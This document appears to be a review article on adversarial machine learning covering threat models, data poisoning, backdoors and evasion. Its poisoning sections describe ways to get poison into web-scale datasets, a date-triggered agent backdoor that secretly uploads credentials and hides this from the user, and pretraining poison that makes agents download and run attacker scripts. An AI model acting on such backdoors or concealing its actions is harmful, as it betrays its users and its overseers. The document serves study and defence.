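# Poisoning, Inference and Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning Systems, and What They Mean for Privacy-Preserving Design

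## The parts of an attack: stage, goal, access and knowledge

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. A model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from rules its programmers wrote, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. An attacker who can alter the data can change the model's behaviour (poisoning). One who can study the finished model, or watch its training, may recover facts about the people in the data (inference). One who can choose the model's inputs can search for ones it gets wrong (evasion). In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

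A technique that hides sensitive training records from one kind of attacker may do nothing against another. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) made "know your adversary" their first rule for designers, who should identify the relevant threats, simulate the attacks and devise countermeasures, all before release. For privacy-preserving protocols, the rule becomes a testable claim that a designer has to model the attacker before designing the protocol. Testing this claim requires a precise way of describing attackers, which requires some knowledge of what they attack.

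### The life of a model

Suppose three hospitals want software that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Each hospital has too few photographs to train it alone, and none is allowed to share its patients' photographs with the others. They agree to train one classifier together and sell access to it. A clinic that buys access uploads a photograph and gets back the probability that the lesion is malignant.

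The classifier's first stage is data collection, when staff photograph lesions and dermatologists label each picture. Training then turns the labelled pictures into a model. At release, the hospitals put the model behind a query service, though they might instead ship it inside a phone app. In the prediction stage, the finished model runs on a new photograph. Many papers call this last stage "inference", but that word is better kept for attacks that infer private information. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trace an input from the physical world through a sensor, digital processing and the model to the action taken on the output. An attacker can interfere anywhere on that path, which for the hospitals means the skin, the camera, the image file, the model, or the report that reaches the doctor.

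A model is a function f_w(x) that turns an input x, here the pixel values of a photograph, into an output. The subscript w stands for the parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a number that measures how far an output lies from the correct label. If the classifier gives a malignant lesion a probability of 0.70 of being malignant, the widely used cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36; at a probability of 0.90 the loss falls to about 0.11. Training seeks parameters that make the average loss over all n labelled examples small:

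L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here y_i is the label of example x_i and ℓ is the loss on that one example. The gradient, ∇L(w), has one entry for each parameter: the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where η is a small step size. The computer repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of examples at each step.

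Attackers can also use gradients. A hospital computes its gradient from its patients' photographs, so anyone who sees the gradient has data derived from those photographs. An attacker who has the model can take the gradient with respect to the picture instead of the parameters, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss.

Training is also vulnerable because it lowers only the average error on its examples and assumes that later inputs will resemble them. Papernot and colleagues attribute most attacks to a breach of that assumption, in which the attacker changes the training data or the later inputs and the two no longer match. They add that a model with high average accuracy can still be far off on rare inputs, which an attacker can seek out.

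Several techniques would let the hospitals work together without exchanging photographs. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data and sends model updates to a server, which combines them. Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of these updates. Secure computation uses cryptographic methods to let parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Differential privacy guarantees that one record changes the probability of any output only slightly, within limits set by two numbers, ε and δ. All of these techniques restrict what somebody can see or learn, but none is designed mainly to ensure that the finished classifier gives correct answers.

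### Describing an attacker

A threat model describes an attack in four parts: the stage at which it takes place, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities (what they can see and change) and the attacker's knowledge. One system usually needs several threat models. In *FRAME*, a method for assessing such risks (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), the system's owner fills in a questionnaire for one adversary at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, because they differ in access, knowledge and aims. The hospitals would have to fill it in separately for a participating hospital, the operator of the server, a paying clinic, a patient in front of the camera and a thief with a copy of the model.

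The stage is either training or deployment, the period in which the released model makes predictions. The two overlap when a model keeps learning. If the hospitals retrain every month on the photographs that clinics upload, a clinic can influence training just by using the service. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that continuous training may make such attacks simpler, and that gradual ones may be hard to detect.

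The goal is the property the attacker wants to break. Integrity is correct behaviour, availability is usable service, and privacy is the secrecy of the data or the model. Goals also differ in breadth. A targeted attacker wants an error on one patient's lesion, for example, while an indiscriminate attacker is satisfied with an error on anyone's. Biggio and Roli separate breadth from whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or will accept any. This last distinction disappears for a classifier with only two answers, but it would return if the hospitals trained theirs to distinguish seven kinds of lesion.

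For capabilities, Vassilev and colleagues give a list of six:

- Control of training data lets the attacker insert or modify examples, as a hospital could by adding doctored photographs to its archive.
- Control of the model means control of its parameters. In federated learning, a participant has a share of this power, since it can send the server a malicious update.
- Control of test inputs is what a patient has who sticks something on the skin before the photograph, or a clinic that edits the file before uploading it.
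- Control of source code covers the training program and the third-party libraries it uses, many of which are open source.
- Query access is the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. Every paying clinic has it.
- The label limit is really a restriction. It records whether the attacker can also choose the labels of the examples that he or she plants. A patient who supplies a strange photograph cannot, because the dermatologist does the labelling.

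An attacker's capabilities vary in degree as well as in kind. For example, an attacker may control one training photograph in a thousand or one in ten. Biggio and Roli therefore want designers to measure performance at increasing strengths of attack, and they point out that the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may be more fragile under one than a less accurate classifier.

Attackers are conventionally divided into three types by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (the structure of the function f) and the settings used in training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters. These definitions come from Vassilev and colleagues. Papernot and colleagues had earlier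 called an attack white-box if the attacker had *some* information about the model or its training data, so a white-box result from 2016 may be a gray-box result today.

Researchers assume white-box access mainly to measure the worst case, but it can be realistic, since anyone can try to take apart a model that comes inside a phone app. At the opposite extreme, Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker who knows nothing exists. Anyone who queries the hospitals' service knows that it takes pictures of skin lesions and that its makers trained it on such pictures. That is often enough for the attacker to collect similar images, train a substitute model, work out an attack on the substitute and try it on the real model.

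Biggio and Roli recount a case in which a detector seemed secure because the assumed attacker was too weak. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. When the detector used a nonlinear classifier, their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinearity gave protection. Their attack, however, was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and others then evaded the nonlinear classifier by following its gradient, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. The 0.025% figure applied only to the attack they had first tried. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and the strength of a defence is unknown until it has been tested against one.

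Biggio and Roli also fit goal, capability and knowledge into one formula. With slightly different symbols, the attacker's best choice is

D* = arg max A(D′, k), over all D′ in Φ(D).

D is the set of samples the attacker starts from, Φ(D) contains every altered version of them the attacker can produce, k is the attacker's knowledge, and A measures how well the altered samples serve the goal. For evasion, D might be one photograph of a malignant lesion, Φ(D) all pictures that differ from it by less than some amount, and A the classifier's confidence that the lesion is benign. For poisoning, D is a set of training photographs, and A is the classifier's error after training on them. The formula mostly just records these choices, but it makes missing ones easier to notice. A claim that a classifier is "secure" has no definite meaning unless it specifies A, Φ and k.

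Cryptographers classify attackers differently, by whether they follow the protocol. A semi-honest party follows it but studies everything it sees, while a malicious party may also deviate from it. For example, a semi-honest server would add up the hospitals' updates correctly while trying to work out what each one reveals, whereas a malicious server might send one hospital a rigged model to learn more from its reply. This distinction is independent of the one between white-box and black-box attacks, which concerns what the attacker knows. A semi-honest hospital sends the update that its real photographs yield, so it does not poison anything. A proof of security against semi-honest parties is therefore no evidence that a system resists poisoning.

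### Three classes of attack

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data, updates or weights so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In an inference attack, the attacker uses a model, its outputs or the messages sent during its training to learn something meant to stay private. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model's output is wrong.

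| Class | Stage | Access needed | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Control of training data, source code or the model, sometimes of labels too | Integrity or availability |
| Inference attack | Deployment, or training if the attacker sees the messages | Query access, or sight of the model or of training messages | Privacy |
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of a test input, with query access or some knowledge of the model | Integrity |

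A few attacks fit more than one row. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker must be able to alter both the training data and, later, the test input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need both.

The entry on training messages goes beyond what the standard surveys cover. Papernot and colleagues treat secrecy during training as an ordinary access control problem and set it aside, and Vassilev and colleagues cover privacy attacks on predictive models only at deployment. Leaving out privacy attacks during training makes sense for a company that trains on its own machines, but not for the three hospitals, because their server receives something computed from private photographs in every round.

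Sorting attacks only into those on integrity and those on privacy would leave out attacks that delay or stall a system. In an energy-latency attack, someone with only query access submits inputs that take the model unusual amounts of time or power to process. The answers may all be correct and no private information leaks, but the other clinics have to wait. A hospital does similar harm if it joins the training and then withholds its updates, so that the protocol stalls.

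Attacks on availability and integrity can both work through wrong answers, and Papernot and colleagues grant that the methods are often the same, but the two belong in separate categories because their aims are opposed. An attacker who wants one malignant lesion to pass as benign needs the classifier to work well otherwise, or the hospitals will notice and withdraw it, whereas an attacker on availability wants it withdrawn. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with the NIST taxonomy, describes an availability attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, the filter trains on them as spam, and it then blocks so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off. Routine accuracy tests would probably reveal this damage, but they would miss an error confined to one lesion. A designer who thinks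 only of "integrity" may well test for one kind of attack and forget the other.

### How the classification developed

An influential early taxonomy, published in 2006 by Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley, omitted privacy from the properties an attack can violate. It sorted attacks along three axes. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it does not; it is targeted or indiscriminate; and it violates integrity or availability. The exploratory attacks did include probing a learner for information, but the information was of interest because it helped an intruder get past the network intrusion detector that served as the running example. In 2011, Huang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first version, added privacy violations and acknowledged that the original scheme had not captured them.

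In 2016, Papernot and colleagues extended the analysis from the learning algorithm to the whole path from sensor to action. They consider availability vague for a model in isolation but clear for the system around it. For example, images that force a self-driving car to stop immediately could halt traffic on a motorway.

Biggio and Roli organised the field by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They also objected to the common belief that the field began in 2014, when image classifiers turned out to be easy to fool with changes that people can barely see. Researchers had been defeating spam filters in much the same way since 2004. Their summary table classifies attacks by which of the three properties they violate and whether the attacker controls test or training data. It lists no attack on availability through test inputs and none on privacy through training data, but both kinds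 are now known. Energy-latency attacks are of the first kind. For the second, Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which an attacker who poisons the training set can then infer facts about it more effectively. The three classes are therefore convenient groupings, and an attacker may combine them.

NIST's taxonomy, first issued in January 2024 and revised in March 2025, keeps the three properties for predictive models such as the lesion classifier. Vassilev and colleagues drew up a separate scheme for generative models, which produce text, images or other content. One reason is that large language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page or document that the model will read. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, requires control over outside resources that the model consults, a capability with no counterpart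 among the six for predictive models. The generative scheme also has a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. The older three properties describe misuse poorly, because a user who coaxes forbidden instructions out of a chatbot need not steal a secret or spoil the service for anyone else, and receives exactly the output he or she wanted.

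European law has adopted much of the same vocabulary. The European Commission's *Article 15* page on the AI Act lists data and model poisoning, adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion) and confidentiality attacks among the threats that high-risk systems must address where appropriate. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

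## Poisoning of the training data or the model

A training run can work as it should and still produce a poisoned model if an attacker has changed the photographs, their labels, the code or the weights (the parameters w) that go into it. The damage reaches everyone who uses the model, including people the attacker does not know.

### Kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning degrades a model's performance across its whole task. One of the three hospitals could try this by swapping the labels "benign" and "malignant" on much of its archive. Targeted poisoning aims at one input or a handful, such as the photographs of a single patient. NIST's taxonomy also lists subpopulation poisoning, which aims at everyone who shares certain features, such as patients over 70 with a scalp lesion.

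Backdoor poisoning adds a trigger, such as a small blue dot in the corner of a photograph. A hospital might add this dot to some photographs of malignant lesions and label them benign. A classifier trained on them may then classify any lesion as benign when the dot is present, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changes.

Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but somebody else labels them correctly, can serve any of these goals. NIST considers this realistic for malware detectors, because anyone can submit files to the services that collect samples, and antivirus software supplies the labels. In a method called feature collision, the attacker slightly alters a photograph of a benign lesion until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a malignant lesion the attacker wants to hide. A dermatologist still labels the altered photograph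 benign. Training on it then shifts the network towards classifying nearby representations, including that of the malignant lesion, as benign. Clean-label backdoors usually require more poisoned examples than backdoors where the attacker also controls the labels.

In model poisoning, an attacker changes the model's weights directly instead of the training data. Anyone who publishes a model for download can do this, as can a participant in federated learning. Attackers can also poison the training code. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines the random number generators that training programs use to shuffle examples, set the initial weights and vary the images. According to earlier work reviewed in the paper, an attacker who controls the order of the training examples can lower the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor. Inspecting the data would not reveal this attack,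 because every record is genuine.

### The attacker's two-level problem

A poisoner cannot set the model's behaviour directly. The attacker picks records, and training then picks the parameters, so one optimisation sits inside another. With C for the clean records and P for the planted ones, the attacker looks for

P* = arg max A(w*(P)), over all P in Φ,

where w*(P) = arg min L(w; C ∪ P).

The owner trains the model as usual, so w* minimises the loss L on the clean and planted records together. As before, A measures the attacker's success and Φ contains the attacker's options, which here are all the sets of records the attacker can plant.

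A small classifier illustrates both levels. It places its threshold midway between the means of two classes and assigns anything below the threshold to class A. Class A contains the values 1, 2 and 3, with mean 2, and class B contains 7, 8 and 9, with mean 8, so the threshold is 5. The attacker adds one false A record at 22. The mean of class A rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 22)/4 = 7, the threshold moves to 7.5, and the classifier now assigns the B record at 7 to class A. The solution to the inner problem is a threshold of (38 + x)/8 for a false A record at x. The outer problem is then easy too, since any x between 18 and 26 moves the threshold past 7 while keeping the mean of class A below that of class B.

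No such formula exists for a large neural network, and the attacker can learn the effect of a set of records only by training on it. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, point out that there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 poisoned examples from 900 candidates. They trained a small model on the results of a few hundred trial runs to predict which sets would work, tested the most promising in full, and kept the best. In three backdoor settings on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were chosen, even though the number of examples, the trigger and the clean data stayed the same.

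Methods that score each example separately did worse by 30 percentage points on average, because two strong examples may be redundant and two weak ones may complement each other. Most evaluations of poisoning choose the poisoned examples at random, so they may seriously underestimate what a careful attacker can do.

### From spam filters to backdoors

The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 researchers attacked the spam filter SpamBayes. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues poisoned support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. They treated the attack as a two-level problem, in which the attacker looks for the data that will most increase the error of the model trained on it. All three were attacks on availability. In 2017 Gu and colleagues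 introduced backdoors with BadNets, which added a small patch, the trigger, to some training images and changed their labels. Later researchers blended the trigger into the whole image, or used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings to fool face recognition.

A backdoor counts as poisoning because the blue dot would have no effect if nobody had tampered with the classifier's training. It fits the definition awkwardly, since the patient with the malignant lesion still has to turn up with the dot, and one might call the attack an evasion prepared in advance. But an ordinary evasion attack uses an adversarial example, which works on a model that has not been altered.

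NIST's statement that backdoors require control of both training and test data now looks too narrow, because some triggers occur without the attacker's involvement. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) put a backdoor in agents, which are language models that act on a computer, for instance by running commands. The trigger was a date in 2026, so an attacker would only have to wait once somebody installed the agent. Each poisoned training example was an ordinary conversation with the date changed to 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The replies to the user were left unchanged and didn't mention the upload. The trained agents behaved normally under earlier dates. Under a 2026 date, they ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned it.

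### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

For years, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an attacker could do this.

The "split-view" attack exploits datasets that consist of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. In 2023 an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. The buyer could replace the images but not the captions, which are stored in the list.

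The "frontrunning" attack targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's moderators revert vandalism within minutes on average, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. But the snapshot program went through the articles in a documented order, which let an attacker predict to the minute when it would reach a given page. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even after a moderator removes it from the site.

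Carlini and colleagues reported both weaknesses to the maintainers and did not poison any data. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They showed that an attacker could cheaply insert poisoned data into such a dataset, but did not establish how much would be needed to compromise a large model.

### How many documents a language model needs

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption implied that they would be harder to poison.

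Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by using the same numbers of poisoned documents across different model and training-set sizes. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained separate models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

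To measure the attack's success, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the resulting text. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was just as vulnerable.

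The backdoor denied service by making the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and it did not affect the model's other output. It did not make the model disclose secrets or give forbidden advice, and it did not let the attacker choose what the model would write. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product.

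The researchers also tested other behaviours on a smaller scale. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, but continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In fine-tuning, they planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The published evidence therefore covers harmful compliance only when an attacker can poison the fine-tuning data.

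Getting 250 documents into a training set is harder than writing them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an attacker could do this by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a simulation on stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove foreign-language and low-quality pages. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated posting. The true number of pages may be much higher, because the estimate rests on one open filtering pipeline and ignores the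 sites' own protection against bots. Advertisements would not work, because their text does not appear in the crawled pages.

### Backdoors that outlast later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues examined whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens with a poison rate of 0.1%, then turned them into command-line agents through three further stages of training on clean data. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time.

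One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place on a web page or in a message that the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which would appear on that company's machines without any action by the attacker. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

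| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

A single attempt succeeds less often than these figures suggest, though an agent in daily use would encounter the trigger many times. The attack depended heavily on how the documents phrased the rule. The figures in the table come from documents that stated it in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. When the documents imitated a conversation in which an assistant obeys the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% with the file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn the prose version as something like a fact about the world, which later training on conversations never corrects. Models trained the same way but without the poisoned documents never issued the command, even with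 the trigger in the prompt, so the behavior came from the poisoned pretraining data.

These results fit poorly with the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run with the largest model. These short documents held about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 that sufficed for gibberish at every size Souly and colleagues tried. A command that has to survive three stages of clean training evidently takes far more poison than gibberish that nobody tries to remove. Hu and colleagues did not keep the number of poisoned documents fixed while enlarging the dataset, so their experiment does not show whether the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

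Model size also has no uniform effect on how well poisoning survives. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. At 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoned pretrained model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Less of the bias remained in larger models, whereas the backdoors of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with size. Instruction tuning may change a model's general preferences but seldom its response to one particular kind of file path. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

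### When the clean data matters

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and clean examples independently, in 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when these made up almost half the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, though the number needed was higher. But whether the backdoor stayed hidden depended on the clean examples, which taught the model not to issue the command without the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful runs produced a model that issued the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

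*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor formed only when the training data also included clean examples. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contain no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself even when that output seems unrelated. A copy trained on these poisoned lists alone never answered in German. Another copy was trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. It answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name Michael and to none of the others. Equally long training on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the longer training was not the cause.

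Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned set, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the effect vanishes in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves only the name. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that carries over to conversations containing the trigger:

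L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a measures how strongly training resists a changed response to the task, and c measures the same for the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03. With only 50 poisoned examples, L does not rise above 0.03, however much clean data is added.

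The experiments followed this pattern. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers. With 100,000 clean lists, it still needed about 500 poisoned ones to answer in German. The effect also appeared in a classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The classifier misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

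The near-constant number still holds as a minimum, but we can no longer assume that clean data is at worst neutral. Souly and colleagues probably did not see the effect because all their training sets held plenty of clean text for contrast. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, mostly trained only small add-ons to the weights, and did not test pretraining.

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 describe how poisoning scales, and in both the poisoned share of the data matters. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out exactly how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of the data. For a linear classifier, the necessary strength scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth of the share needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a nonlinear feature of its own, the strength scales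 as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik present this as consistent with the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned records is enough. Strictly, the result only weakens the dependence on the share, because an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned records would still need a slightly stronger trigger as the dataset grows.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies general damage instead of backdoors. In its pretraining runs, the rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and the exponent a is not a whole number. A smooth model of training predicts a = 2, because a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the distance. The paper derives fractional exponents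 from data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Cutting off the extremes during training limits the poison's influence but loses some of that information. The exponent depends on how the amount of data compares with the number of dimensions, and in the pretraining runs it also drifted with model size and training time. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything would therefore achieve almost nothing with 250 documents in a huge dataset.

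### Defences and their limits

Data filtering removes suspicious records before training. An early method, RONI, drops a record if adding it to the training set lowers accuracy, and later methods look for outliers in the network's internal representations. In the small classifier, a rule that rejects values above 10 would stop the false record at 22. The attacker could instead add four false A records at 10, which would move the threshold to about 7.3 and again misclassify the B record at 7. Filters generally work best when the attacker has poisoned a large part of the data, and less well against a few inconspicuous records. Two well-known filters failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. The prose documents of Hu and colleagues contain no odd format to search for, and if a few hundred documents are enough for an attack, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Clarke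 and colleagues add that a batch of data can pass a test on its own and still create a backdoor once the owner mixes it with similar clean data.

According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have mostly tested backdoor defences with at most 5% of the data poisoned. Those tests suit an outsider who has to avoid notice, but they don't cover a dishonest company that builds the model itself and can poison as much of the data as it likes.

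Robust training limits the influence of poisoned records that get into the training data, for example by ignoring the records with the largest losses. A simple version for the small classifier replaces the means with medians. The false record at 22 then moves the threshold only from 5 to 5.25, but three false records at 10 move it to 7.25, and the attack succeeds again. Such methods work only if the number of poisoned records stays below some limit. Differential privacy also bounds the influence of each record, but it usually reduces accuracy.

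A partitioned ensemble makes such a limit explicit. The owner splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A planted record lands in one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 51 models vote 40 to 11 that a lesion is malignant. Fourteen planted records could at worst make the vote 26 to 25, so the answer stands whatever those records contain. This proof, called a certificate, holds against every attack within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. However, each model is less accurate because it learns from only 1/51 of the data. Certifying an answer against 250 poisoned documents would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, which is impractical for large language models that must each be pretrained.

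Trigger search examines the finished model. Neural Cleanse, the first such method, looks for a small pattern that reliably makes the model assign images to one class. It assumes a fixed pattern in a fixed place, which doesn't hold for triggers such as a date or a whole family of file paths. Another approach trains a second model to tell backdoored models from clean ones, but that requires thousands of example models. Khaddaj and colleagues showed in 2023 that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, a classifier that associates a surgeon's ink mark with malignancy has learned much the same kind of thing as one with a blue-dot backdoor.

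Provenance records track where data came from and whether it has changed. Against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of every item, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. But a harmless change such as resizing an image also alters the hash, so users who discard mismatched items lose good data. Against frontrunning, curators can take their snapshots in random order or wait until moderators have reviewed recent edits. These defences don't help if the data was already malicious when the curator first collected it. To address this, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously.

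When a model runs as an agent, its owner can also monitor its actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks every command before it runs. It caught all the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, but the test repeated a single malicious command, so the monitor's performance on others is unknown. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

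### Real incidents

NIST's examples of real poisoning all involve systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users had taught it to post offensive messages. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails in several large campaigns to retrain Gmail's spam filter, hoping that later malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one family of ransomware to make the system misclassify it. None of the three attacks involved a hidden trigger, and the extent of the damage is clear only for Tay, because the product was withdrawn.

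In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to link to subtly faulty code in the hope that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Nobody has publicly shown an effect on any model. The code would have to get through the kind of filtering that stopped most of the comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues. To make models worse in general, the code would also have to make up a noticeable share of the training data.

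## Evasion by altered inputs

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model. If a clinic edits a photograph of a malignant lesion so that the hospitals' classifier labels it benign, the training data and weights stay the same, and the classifier works as usual for everyone else.

### Which changes count

The clinic could also get the answer "benign" by uploading a photograph of a harmless mole, but that answer would be correct. For evasion, the true label has to stay the same while the model's answer changes. A computer cannot check this directly, so researchers usually limit the size of the change instead. In the definition used by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*, an adversarial example is a picture x of class y plus a change δ for which

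f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

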